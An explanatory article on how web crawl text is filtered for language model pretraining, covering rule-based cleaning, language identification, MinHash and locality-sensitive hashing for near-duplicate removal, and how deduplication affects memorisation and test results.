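# How web text is filtered for language model pretraining: deduplication, language identification, perplexity scoring and toxicity removal

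## From web crawl to training text

Web text filtering removes unwanted pages and passages from a crawl of the web before a language model trains on the rest. The remaining text is used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and ways of arguing, but it also learns cookie notices if the corpus, the text that developers assemble for training, contains many of them. Post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants, starts from a model that has already learned from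 whatever text the filters left in.

Recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, according to Held (2026) in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages and given the copies away since 2007. Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* holds over 300 billion pages. The latest snapshot took two weeks to collect and contains 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*. About a third of those pages were at addresses the crawler had never visited before. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, writes that about 60% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from this archive. The largest developers now seem to run their own crawlers, but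 open models still depend on Common Crawl.

Nobody trains on the raw archive. Web pages include menus, footers and advertisements, and according to Hall, a large fraction of pages are spam or junk written to fool Google's crawler. Many pages are also duplicates. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found only 41.4 billion distinct documents among 184.9 billion from twelve years of Common Crawl. Some of the remaining text is machine-generated. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, an English corpus that Google researchers had filtered from a 2019 snapshot, and found that Google Patents contributed more text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so machine translation probably produced many of them, in some cases from error-prone scans of paper documents.

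### The stages and their order

A full pipeline has about eight stages, which usually run in roughly this order:

1. An address blocklist takes in the addresses of crawled pages and passes on those that are not on lists of spam, adult or otherwise unwanted sites.
2. Text extraction takes in a page's HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page, and puts out the main text.
3. Language identification takes in that text and puts out a language label with a confidence score.
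4. Rule-based cleaning takes in labelled documents and puts out those that pass simple counts of words, symbols and repeated lines.
5. Deduplication takes in the whole collection and leaves one copy of each repeated passage or document; for near-copies most teams use MinHash, a method of estimating how much two documents overlap.
6. Quality scoring takes in a document and puts out a number, which developers use to delete the document or to decide how often the model will read it.
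7. Toxicity removal takes in documents and drops those that contain banned words or that a classifier rates as insulting, obscene or hateful.
8. Removal of benchmark answers takes in the corpus together with the tests that developers use to grade models, and drops documents that contain test material.

The last stage exists because test questions and answers are on the open web. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the reference answers of several text-generation tests and found between 2% and 25% of them word for word. A model trained on C4 could score well on those tests by copying the answers.

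Text extraction gets less attention than the other stages, though every later stage works on its output. Common Crawl publishes each page both as the server sent it (the WARC format) and as plain text (WET). The WET files are about a fourteenth of the size, but they still contain menus and other boilerplate. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model whose developers avoided the WET files for this reason and ran the original HTML through Trafilatura, an open-source extractor that separates a page's main text from its navigation. However, open-source parsers often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, the company that released the open-weight model Beam in November 2026. Reflection's engineers wrote a replacement.

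Teams order the filtering steps differently. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares three well-known English pipelines. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, removes near-duplicates last, after all its rules. DCLM-baseline, from an academic consortium, removes them earlier and finishes with a learned quality classifier. C4 had no such classifier. The paper also illustrates why pipelines stack several crude filters. Some website owners run Iocaine, a program that feeds AI crawlers endless generated nonsense. DCLM's quality classifier, applied directly, rates 89.7% of this output as good enough to keep, but in the full pipeline none of it reaches the classifier, because language identification removes 93.9% and simple rules remove the rest.

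### Cleaning by rules

Rule-based cleaning needs no trained model. A program counts features of each line or document, such as words, and deletes those that fall on the wrong side of a threshold. According to Dodge and colleagues' summary, C4 first deletes lines that have fewer than three words or do not end in sentence-closing punctuation. Menu entries, buttons and headlines rarely end in a full stop, so the punctuation rule removes most of them. C4 then deletes documents that have fewer than five sentences, contain a word from a list of obscenities, or contain "Lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers put on unfinished pages. It also deletes documents that a language detector rates as less than 0.99 likely to be English.

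These steps reduced the snapshot from 1.4 trillion tokens of English to 156 billion. The word list accounts for a small part of the loss, since 198 billion tokens would have remained without it.

A second family of rules comes from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021, and its web corpus MassiveWeb. These rules apply to whole documents. They remove very short pages, pages dense with symbols such as hash signs, and pages where repeated lines, paragraphs or short phrases make up more than a set share of the text. Another rule requires a few very common English words, such as "the", "of" and "with", which appear in almost all running prose but are usually missing from lists of search keywords. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) notes that FineWeb, a corpus of 18.5 trillion tokens, adapted both families. Most open corpora since have used some version of them.

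Rules that remove pages with few letters and many symbols can also remove pages of algebra. Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan checked samples of the text that each conventional rule removed. They loosened three rules and dropped five, including an upper limit on length that had been deleting long technical specifications.

| Property of the document | Conventional rule removes it at | Revised rule removes it at |
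|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 50 or fewer | 25 or fewer |
| Symbols per word | more than 0.1 | more than 0.38 |
| Share of alphabetic characters | below 0.8 | below 0.26 |
| Share of lines that are bullet points | 0.9 or more | no rule |
| Share of lines that end in an ellipsis | 0.3 or more | no rule |
| Median word length | 3 characters or fewer | no rule |
| Required common words | 2 or fewer | no rule |

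They also let pages on mathematics, science and code skip the rules altogether. The revised rules kept 87.3% of the 39.1 billion documents, while the conventional rules would have kept 32.6%. Reflection's engineers got a similar result when they ran the standard MassiveWeb rules over the technical web text they had already chosen for Beam. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of three collections, about 1.8 trillion in all.

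Neither figure proves that the lost text was worth having. Reflection's test measures how far the old rules disagree with Reflection's own filters. Li and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models, and training on their corpus gave an average score across ten benchmarks 1.8 percentage points higher than training on DCLM. But the two corpora differ at every stage, so the looser rules alone may not explain the whole difference. In a narrower comparison, they tested rule-based cleaning alone against their full method, which adds a model's quality scores after the rules. The resulting models performed about equally well, but the full method kept roughly twice as much text, which is a real gain for a developer who needs 20 trillion tokens.

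### CCNet, an early pipeline

In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) set out to extract clean text in as many languages as possible, including those with little more than a small Wikipedia. They first removed duplicate paragraphs from the February 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, which contained 24 terabytes of plain text. Their program lowercased each paragraph, replaced every digit with a zero and stripped punctuation and accents, so that two copies of a notice with different dates would match. It then computed a hash for each paragraph, a short number that is the same whenever the text is the same, and deleted paragraphs whose hash had already appeared.

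Repeated paragraphs made up 70% of the text. The program catches more of them when it can hold more of the snapshot in memory. Comparing one of the snapshot's 1,600 pieces only with itself left 42% of the characters, while comparing it with 100 pieces left 28%. The team used blocks of 50 pieces, about 3% of the snapshot, so copies in different blocks survived.

Next, a classifier identified the most probable language of each page from a set of 176. The program added pages that scored above 0.5 to the collection for their language and discarded the rest. A final step sorted pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, without deleting any. The output was 1.5 billion documents in 174 languages, with 532 billion tokens of English, 101 billion of Russian and 92 billion of Chinese.

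An earlier pipeline, on which CCNet builds, identified languages before removing duplicates. Wenzek and colleagues ran both orders on 1% of the snapshot and counted the documents each produced per language. Removing duplicates first yielded more documents in many languages, and the smallest languages gained most, because short pages in these languages may carry English cookie warnings and menus that outweigh their own text. The classifier then labels such a page English or cannot identify a language. These warnings and menus recur across thousands of sites, so deduplication removes them and the classifier can recognise the page's own language. In this test, the researchers only counted documents; they did not check how many of the additional pages were labelled correctly or train a model on them.

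### Datakit and Beam

By 2026 a team could start from text that others had already filtered. One example is Datakit, the pipeline of Marin, a project at Open Athena to develop language models in the open. Held says Datakit began with 152 open datasets that together held 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the volume came from a few publishers, such as the chip maker NVIDIA, the research institute AI2 and Hugging Face, which had mostly done their own extraction and cleaning.

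Datakit's removals are correspondingly small. Deduplication across all the datasets removed 2.33 billion documents with 2.13 trillion tokens, about 8% of the total. Many open datasets descend from the same crawls, so a page that is unique within one can still have a duplicate in another. The search for benchmark answers removed the whole of any document that shared a run of 13 words with a test. This took out 13.66 billion tokens, or about one in 1,800. According to Held, one reason to check even curated data is that a file labeled "train" may contain a benchmark's test questions.

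After that, Datakit does not delete any documents for low quality. It assigns each document to one of 40 topics and one of five quality bands, which makes 200 buckets. The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these buckets, and a regression on their benchmark scores predicts which mixture works best. If the regression gives a low-quality bucket a low weight, less of its text goes into the training mixture.

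The contrast between CCNet's 70% and Datakit's 8% does not mean that the web has become less repetitive. Reflection started from 245 billion raw HTML pages, some from Common Crawl and some from other suppliers, and only 97 billion remained once it had removed exact copies. Its later stages cut the text, other than the non-English pages that it processed separately, as follows (in trillions of tokens):

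| Type of page | Before | After near-duplicate removal | After rules | After quality classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 (none applied) |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Science and engineering | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Other English | 100.82 | 46.96 | 14.87 | 6.69 |
| Total | 111.01 | 52.67 | 19.50 | 9.74 |

After exact copies were removed from ordinary English web text, about one in fifteen of the remaining tokens survived the other steps. Reflection searched for the rules in this table separately in each type of page.

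### What better data is worth

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much such work has contributed to progress. They picked an open model recipe (architecture, optimiser, training settings) and a public corpus to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At their largest budget, 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, meaning a model trained on the 2025 corpus needed about a twelfth of the computation to reach the same score. Newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent of each other.

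Filtering does not explain the whole gain of 12.0. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, held only about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the 2025 corpora draw on crawls of the whole web, so part of the gain comes from wider collection and better extraction. The budget was also tiny by current standards. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less at large scale, because a small model has little capacity to waste on junk, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over a small, clean set. Reflection's experiments are consistent with this. Its engineers ranked English web text by quality, divided it into twenty slices and trained models on the top ones. The top three slices worked best at the smallest scale and the top six at the largest. For Beam, which is far larger, they kept the top nine.

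## Finding near-duplicates with MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

CCNet's paragraph hashes match two copies of a notice only if their letters are identical, but much of the repetition on the web is inexact. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found two pages in C4 that advertise flights in nearly the same words, except that one is about Halifax to Basel and the other about Maui to Dubrovnik. An ordinary hash cannot match such pages, because changing a single character gives a completely different number. Finding these near-duplicates, documents that match except for small differences, requires measuring how much two documents overlap.

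Finding near-duplicates also requires a way to avoid comparing every pair of documents. A billion documents make about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> pairs, and a machine checking a billion pairs a second would need 16 years. Broder, Glassman and colleagues (1997), in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, faced this problem with 30 million pages from the AltaVista search engine. They estimated that the work would take about a quadrillion comparisons, so they compared small samples of each page instead. Most teams that prepare language model data still use a version of their method. Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2024), in *LSHBloom*, list GPT-3, Gopher, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers did so.

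### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

A shingle is a short run of consecutive words or characters. To compare two documents, a program first turns each one into the set of its shingles. With three-word shingles, "the cat sat on the mat" becomes "the cat sat", "cat sat on", "sat on the" and "on the mat". "The cat sat on the rug" has the same first three and ends with "on the rug". Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles that both documents contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

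J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two sentences share three shingles out of five, so their similarity is 0.6. Similarity ranges from 0 for documents with no shingles in common to 1 for documents with the same shingles.

The result depends on the length of the shingles. Single words give the cat sentences a similarity of 0.67, and five-word shingles, which Lee and colleagues used, give 0.33. Broder (1997), in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, explained that a changed word alters every shingle that contains it, so long shingles exaggerate small edits, while single words ignore order and give any reshuffling of a page a perfect score. Short shingles also make unrelated texts look alike, because common phrases appear in many texts. The pipeline for scanned books in *Institutional Books* (2026) uses runs of nine characters for this reason, although it compares them with a different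 fingerprint, SimHash.

Document length also affects the similarity score. Suppose someone changes one word in the middle of a page. With five-word shingles, five old shingles disappear and five new ones take their place. A 500-word page has 496 shingles, so the similarity between the old and new versions is 491/501, or 0.98. It is 41/51, or 0.80, for a 50-word page and 0.52 for a 20-word page. Many teams set their threshold at 0.80, so the same edit can make a short page count as new text while a long one still counts as a duplicate. *Institutional Books* excluded pages with fewer than 50 characters, not counting spaces, from the comparison.

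### MinHash

Computing the similarity exactly requires both sets of shingles, and a long page has thousands. MinHash replaces each set with a signature, a short list of numbers from which a program can estimate the similarity. It relies on hash functions that give every shingle an effectively random number, but always the same number for the same shingle. For each function, the program hashes all the shingles in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Here are three made-up hash functions applied to the cat sentences:

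| Shingle | Found in | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat | both | 71 | 12 | 55 |
| cat sat on | both | 18 | 80 | 39 |
| sat on the | both | 44 | 37 | 20 |
| on the mat | first only | 63 | 29 | 8 |
| on the rug | second only | 90 | 51 | 66 |
| Smallest in the first sentence | | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Smallest in the second sentence | | 18 | 12 | 20 |

The minimums agree for two of the three functions, which suggests a similarity of 0.67. The true value is 0.6.

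This works because a random hash function puts the five shingles in a random order, and each of them is equally likely to come first. If the first one is in both sentences, it is the smallest in both, and the minimums agree. If it is in only one sentence, the other sentence must have a different minimum. So the minimums agree exactly when the first shingle is one of the three shared ones, and the chance of that is 3/5. In general, the chance is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the Jaccard similarity. (This ignores the rare case in which two different shingles get the same number.)

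With one hash function, two documents either match or don't. With k independent functions, the estimate of J is the share of positions where their signatures agree, and its standard error is the square root of J(1 − J)/k. For J = 0.8 and k = 112, that is about 0.04. Halving the error takes four times as many hashes. Broder's version used a single random ordering and kept the smallest values from it. He thought 100 values reasonable and 200 more than enough.

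### Banding

Signatures make each comparison fast, but there are still 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> comparisons to make. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids nearly all of them. The program splits every signature into b bands of r numbers each. For each band, it sorts the documents into buckets, and two documents land in the same bucket only if all r of their numbers agree. Two documents that share a bucket in at least one band become a candidate pair, and the program compares only candidate pairs.

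For two documents with similarity s, the chance of becoming candidates follows in a few steps:

- One particular number agrees with probability s.
- All r numbers in a band agree with probability s<sup>r</sup>.
- A band fails to match with probability 1 − s<sup>r</sup>.
- All b bands fail with probability (1 − s<sup>r</sup>)<sup>b</sup>.
- At least one band matches with probability P(s) = 1 − (1 − s<sup>r</sup>)<sup>b</sup>.

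Plotting this against s gives an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 for dissimilar documents and close to 1 for very similar ones. Its value is slightly above 63% at s = (1/b)<sup>1/r</sup>, which is a useful estimate of where the steep part lies. Increasing r moves the curve to the right because more numbers have to agree at once, while increasing b moves it to the left because the documents have more chances to match.

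*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) gives the setting for FineWeb as 112 hashes in 14 bands of 8. Two recent projects used 64 hashes but divided them differently. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a Somali corpus with 16 bands of 4, and Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, used 8 bands of 8 on Polish books and periodicals from 1800 to 1918. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hashes, in 450 bands of 20. (They write b for the hashes in a band and r for the number of bands, the reverse of the letters here.) The developers of RefinedWeb, the web corpus in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), adopted the same setting. For their experiments, the team behind *DataComp-LM* (2024) had a program search for a cheaper setting with nearly the same curve, and it found 93 bands of 15. The formula gives these chances of catching a pair:

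| Similarity | 16 bands of 4 | 8 bands of 8 | 14 bands of 8 | 93 bands of 15 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 3% | 5% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 89% | 13% | 21% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 38% | 56% | 36% | 30% |
| 0.75 | over 99% | 57% | 77% | 71% | 76% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | 77% | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

FineWeb's 112 hashes and Lee and colleagues' 9,000 are about equally likely to catch a pair of documents with a similarity of 0.75. The extra hashes make the curve steeper, so the larger setting catches more pairs at 0.8 and far fewer at 0.6. It also requires a program to compute, store and compare 80 times as many hashes per document, but this still uses little electricity compared with training. Lee and colleagues' run over all of English C4 used about 41.5 kilowatt-hours, while they estimate that training a 1.5-billion-parameter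 model on the corpus for two passes used 5,860.

### From candidate pairs to one copy

FineWeb's pipeline treats every candidate pair as a match, so it matches about one in five pairs whose similarity is only 0.6. Other teams check the candidates first. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) merged existing Arabic, Turkish and Hindi corpora and accepted a pair only if the similarity estimated from the full signatures was at least 0.8. This check takes little time, but the estimate has a sampling error of 0.04, so a pair near the threshold can be wrongly accepted or rejected. The Somali corpus's developers computed the exact similarity from the shingles. They needed a check because 16 bands of 4 let through most pairs with a similarity of only 0.5.

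Lee and colleagues required an exact Jaccard similarity above 0.8, and then an edit similarity above 0.8 as well. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Edit similarity is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer text. Unlike Jaccard similarity, it accounts for order and repetition. With three-word shingles, "a rose is a rose" and "a rose is a rose is a rose" have identical shingle sets and a Jaccard similarity of 1, but an edit similarity of only 0.63. The cat sentences score lower on Jaccard similarity (0.6) than on edit similarity (0.83). Edit distance is much slower to compute, since the work can grow with the square of the document's length, so it is practical only for pairs that have already passed a faster test.

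Most programs then use union-find to turn the accepted pairs into clusters. This method starts with every document in its own cluster and merges two clusters whenever a pair links them. Each final cluster contains all the documents connected by a chain of matches. In the Somali corpus, this produced 82,679 clusters from 196,575 documents. Keeping one document from each cluster removed 113,896 documents, about a tenth of the corpus.

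Teams differ in which document they keep from each cluster. Alrashed and Orabona kept the first one their program read, and Kocur kept the longest. Some teams also use the clusters to weight pages or judge their quality. The pipeline in *Fine PT-PT Web* stores a weight with each surviving page, so that a developer can repeat pages that had many copies. It caps the weight for very large clusters, which are usually spam or boilerplate. Alrashed and Orabona took it as a sign of quality if a cluster contained pages from at least two of the corpora they had merged, reasoning that separate teams had chosen to keep that text.

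Union-find can put dissimilar pages in the same cluster, a well-known fault called chaining. Suppose a news site's front page lists nine headlines, each treated as one shingle, and every day a new headline replaces the oldest. Monday's and Tuesday's pages share eight headlines out of ten, so their similarity is 0.8, as is that of Tuesday's and Wednesday's. Monday's and Wednesday's pages share only seven out of eleven, or 0.64. With a threshold of 0.8 they do not match, but union-find puts them in one cluster because Tuesday's page matches both. By the tenth day, the front page shares no headlines with the first day's but is still in the same cluster, so a program that keeps only the first page will delete the tenth.

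Broder noted in 1997 that resemblance is not transitive, so two documents that both resemble a third may not resemble each other. He also noted that the distance 1 − J obeys the triangle inequality, which limits how far similarity can fall along a short chain. If two links each have a similarity of at least 0.8, the documents at the ends must have a similarity of at least 0.6. After five such links, the guaranteed minimum is zero. Lee and colleagues found that most near-duplicate clusters in C4 (1.8 million) were single pairs, in which chaining is impossible. But 280 clusters contained more than 5,000 pages each, and the largest had 250,933.

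Several methods limit chaining. Broder suggested choosing a representative for each cluster and comparing new documents only with that. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes a pipeline for source code that uses 17 bands of 15 hashes and links two files only if they share at least one, two or three bands, depending on the file type. By the banding formula, two files with a similarity of 0.9 have a 98% chance of sharing at least one band but only a 71% chance of sharing at least three, so the stricter rule also misses more true copies. The pipeline also keeps half the files in each cluster instead of just one, which saves some files that chaining would have removed but leaves real duplicates in the corpus.

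### Misses and false matches

With 14 bands of 8 hashes, the program misses about one in thirteen pairs at a similarity of 0.8. Pages with many copies are less likely to be missed, because chaining lets a page join a cluster by matching any one of its copies.

More serious misses come from copies that have low Jaccard similarity. If a 5,000-word page reprints a 500-word article, the two have a similarity of only about 0.1. Broder defined a separate measure for this case, containment, which divides the number of shared shingles by the number in the shorter document. But samples for estimating containment have to grow with the length of the document, while a MinHash signature has a fixed size. Kocur's deduplication removed 418 of 298,102 Polish documents, which made up 0.2% of the text. A containment test on documents set aside for evaluation then found that about 6% of them were at least half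 contained in the training text. Kocur adds that a clean transcription and a scan of the same book in its old spelling share so few shingles that the method cannot match them. Catching such copies requires other methods, which search for repeated passages if the copy is partial and compare meaning if it is reworded.

Some false matches come from boilerplate. Broder and colleagues found that nearly all the shingles that appeared in more than 1,000 of their pages were machine-generated. These shingles either made no difference or created a false resemblance between unrelated pages, so the team ignored them. Modern pipelines avoid much of this problem by extracting the main text before computing shingles.

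False positives are harder to define when most of a page is a template. Lee and colleagues found two advertisements for parking near different restaurants among the pairs just above their edit threshold. A model learns little from training on the same sales text twice. But most of the duplicates they saw in Wikipedia were automatically generated pages, such as sports results, in which the few words that differ are the useful information. Deleting one of two such pages removes a result that may appear nowhere else in the corpus. MinHash cannot distinguish these cases because it counts differing shingles regardless of what they contain.

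### Making the method scale

An ordinary LSH index stores the bands of every signature in a hash table, so the table grows with the corpus. In a test by Khan and colleagues on 39 million academic papers, the standard Python implementation took over 37 hours and needed more than 200 gigabytes of disk space. Their replacement, LSHBloom, took three hours and needed 11 gigabytes.

LSHBloom replaces the table with a Bloom filter for each band. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits, all initially 0. To add an item, the program uses several hashes of it to choose positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To test an item, it checks the positions given by the same hashes. If any bit is 0, the item is new, and if all are 1, it is probably already there, though other items may have set those bits by chance. LSHBloom reduces each band of a signature to one number and tests it in that band's filter,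 and a hit in any band marks the document as a duplicate. If each filter has a false-positive rate of p, the chance that at least one of b filters gives a false hit is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>b</sup>. Longer filters can make this chance as small as desired. At an overall false-positive rate of one in 10 billion, nine filters for 10 billion documents would take 590 gigabytes.

Much of the speedup comes from better code. Khan and colleagues rewrote one hashing function in Rust, which made LSHBloom 11 times faster from start to finish. By that figure, the earlier version would have taken about 33 hours, not much less than the ordinary index. The Bloom filters do account for the saving in disk space, but they show only that a similar document has already appeared, not which one, so the program can't check the match or build clusters.

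Khan and colleagues also measured accuracy, using a test collection with known duplicates. They made it from 50,000 scientific documents by running different text extractors on the same article or cutting copies short at random. LSHBloom and the ordinary index performed almost identically, and both found between 70% and 90% of the duplicates. Methods that count repeated word sequences found more duplicates but also flagged more documents that had none. The best settings in this test, single words as shingles and a threshold of 0.5, were unusual. The truncated copies may explain the low threshold, since an article cut in half has a similarity of roughly 0.5 to the original. The settings may not suit web pages, where sharing half the words is weaker evidence of copying.

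Corpora also keep growing. Common Crawl publishes new snapshots throughout the year, and rerunning deduplication over everything each time is wasteful. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026), in *PUFFER*, describe a system that the company Zyphra built for adding new releases to an existing index. It reduces each band to a 64-bit number and stores these numbers in sorted files on disk. With 16 bands, that is 128 bytes per document. The program checks each new release against itself and then looks up its numbers in the older files by binary search. From time to time it merges four files into a larger one, so that there are never too many to search. Zyphra's engineers compared it with three alternatives on made-up band data, in releases of 25 million documents:

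| Index | Documents reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary table in memory | 174 million | exceeded a memory limit of 900 GiB |
| Milvus, a database with MinHash search | 187 million | ten-hour limit |
| LSHBloom | 600 million | ten-hour limit |
| PUFFER | 1 billion | finished in 1.75 hours |

These times leave out shingling and hashing. Preparing the signatures took nearly three hours per release with the Python library that the engineers used for the ordinary table and LSHBloom, or almost five days for all forty releases on a single process. A faster index therefore shortens the whole job much less than the table suggests, although signatures are easy to compute on many machines at once. In a test on real text that included every step, PUFFER processed 2.5 billion documents, split into 100 releases, in about five hours on eight machines. It removed about 2% of the first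 release and about 40% of the last ones, because there was much more earlier text for later releases to match.

PUFFER also lets a developer withdraw a dataset from the index, for example after a complaint about its licence. This took between two milliseconds and six minutes in an index of ten billion entries per band. Withdrawal does not restore the pages that PUFFER had rejected as copies of that dataset, so a developer has to process the affected releases again to recover them. LSHBloom would need a complete rebuild to remove a dataset, since many documents may have set the same bit. Its filters also have a fixed capacity, and Yang and colleagues found that false positives increase once a corpus exceeds that capacity.

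Yang and colleagues chose not to build clusters, partly because boilerplate would link huge numbers of pages together. This saves memory but does not fully prevent chaining. Within a release, PUFFER removes a document if it shares a band with an earlier one, even if the earlier one is itself a duplicate. Across releases, the index also keeps the numbers for documents it rejected as copies of older text. If the nine-headline front pages arrived in order, each could match the page from the day before, and only the first would be kept.

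*FOLD* (2026) instead deduplicates growing corpora with a graph that links each document to its nearest neighbours. According to Yang and colleagues, it finds 94% to 97% of the duplicates that a reference method finds, on up to 30 million documents. However, the graph has to stay in memory. Yang and colleagues had no access to FOLD's code, so they tested a similar graph, which exceeded their 900 GiB memory limit at 449 million documents.

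Reflection's engineers put more effort into checking matches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pipeline that first removes exact copies by hashing, then uses MinHash to find candidate pairs, and finally compares each pair by edit distance over tokens. If two documents are similar enough, the pipeline deletes the one with the lower rank, which depends mainly on source and quality. The engineers prioritized speed and catching as many duplicates as possible, and accepted some false matches. For some highly repetitive clusters and very long documents, the pipeline skips the full edit-distance check and deletes by rank alone. This reduces computation, but chaining is most likely to have joined pages that differ in large, repetitive clusters.

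## What removing duplicates does to a model

How much a missed or false match matters depends on how repeated text affects a model. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, even though C4's developers had already deleted repeated paragraphs. The sentence, a garbled piece of advice about wedding designs, also appeared 61 times in C4's validation set, which developers hold back to test how well a model predicts text it was not trained on.

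### Repeated passages and suffix arrays

MinHash compares whole documents, so it leaves a repeated sentence alone if the rest of each page is different. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote a second program that finds exact repeated passages wherever they occur. It joins all the documents into one long sequence and builds a suffix array, a list of every position in the sequence, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the list looks like this:

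| Starting letter | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 6 | a |
| 4 | ana |
| 2 | anana |
| 1 | banana |
| 5 | na |
| 3 | nana |

The second and third entries both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice, at letters 4 and 2. Copies of a passage are always next to each other in the sorted list, however far apart they are in the corpus, so the program can find every repeat by going through the list once and comparing neighbours. When two documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens, Lee and colleagues deleted it from one of them and kept the rest of the document.

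Removing repeated 50-token passages cut 7.18% of the tokens in C4, while MinHash removed 3.04% of the documents. Of the documents that MinHash removed, 77% also contained a repeated 50-token passage. The suffix array used to find these passages takes 8 bytes per token, or about 1.2 terabytes for C4. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens would need 160 terabytes, so developers usually split large corpora into shards and search each one separately.

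### Copying from the training text

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on the output of each method. They had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and counted a token as copied if it belonged to a 50-token run that also appeared in the training data. These are the shares of copied tokens:

| Training text | After one pass | After two passes |
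|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 6 to 14, depending on the method and the number of passes. It did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Removing repeated passages from the training data lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) by almost 3 points on Wikipedia.

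Duplicates also distort test results. MinHash matched 4.6% of C4's validation pages, and 14.4% of those in RealNews, a corpus of news articles, to near-copies in the training text. Transformer-XL, an earlier model trained on a corpus of news sentences, had a perplexity of 10.11 on validation sentences with near-copies in its training text and 23.58 on the others. A developer who compares models on such a set may choose the one that has memorised the most training text.

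Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models reproduce a passage depending on how many times it occurs in the training text. When a passage occurred ten times, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurred once, so the rate grew roughly with the cube of the count. They also tested two of Lee and colleagues' models, and the one trained on deduplicated text reproduced about a twentieth as much training text as the other.

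*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports a smaller effect in the same family of models. When prompted with the beginning of a passage that had fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained on that dataset completed the passage word for word 3.6% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the model trained without repeated passages. Deduplication did not help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, perhaps because it had missed some of the copies. All three papers tested the same few models, so their figures do not independently confirm one another.

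Lee and colleagues also list harms they did not measure. A model needs to memorise some things, such as facts and famous quotations. Credits and source lines often recur across pages, so removing repeated passages could delete an attribution and leave the text it belongs to. Deduplication does nothing about a password or medical record that appears only once, although Kandpal and colleagues found that models rarely reproduce such text. Memorisation also has other causes. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a tool for predicting which passages a model will memorise even after MinHash has removed the duplicates.

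### Near-copies count too

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested whether altered copies of a passage also contribute to memorisation, in which case an exact search for duplicates would not be enough. They planted artificial 100-token passages, together with altered copies, in the training text of four models with one to three billion parameters. They then measured how reliably someone could tell from a model's predictions that it had been trained on the original passage, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones.

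| Change to the copy | Worth, as a share of an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed strengthen memorisation more than one exact copy does. Paraphrases have a smaller effect, which comes mostly from the words they share with the original. The paraphrases that shared the most words had the largest effect.

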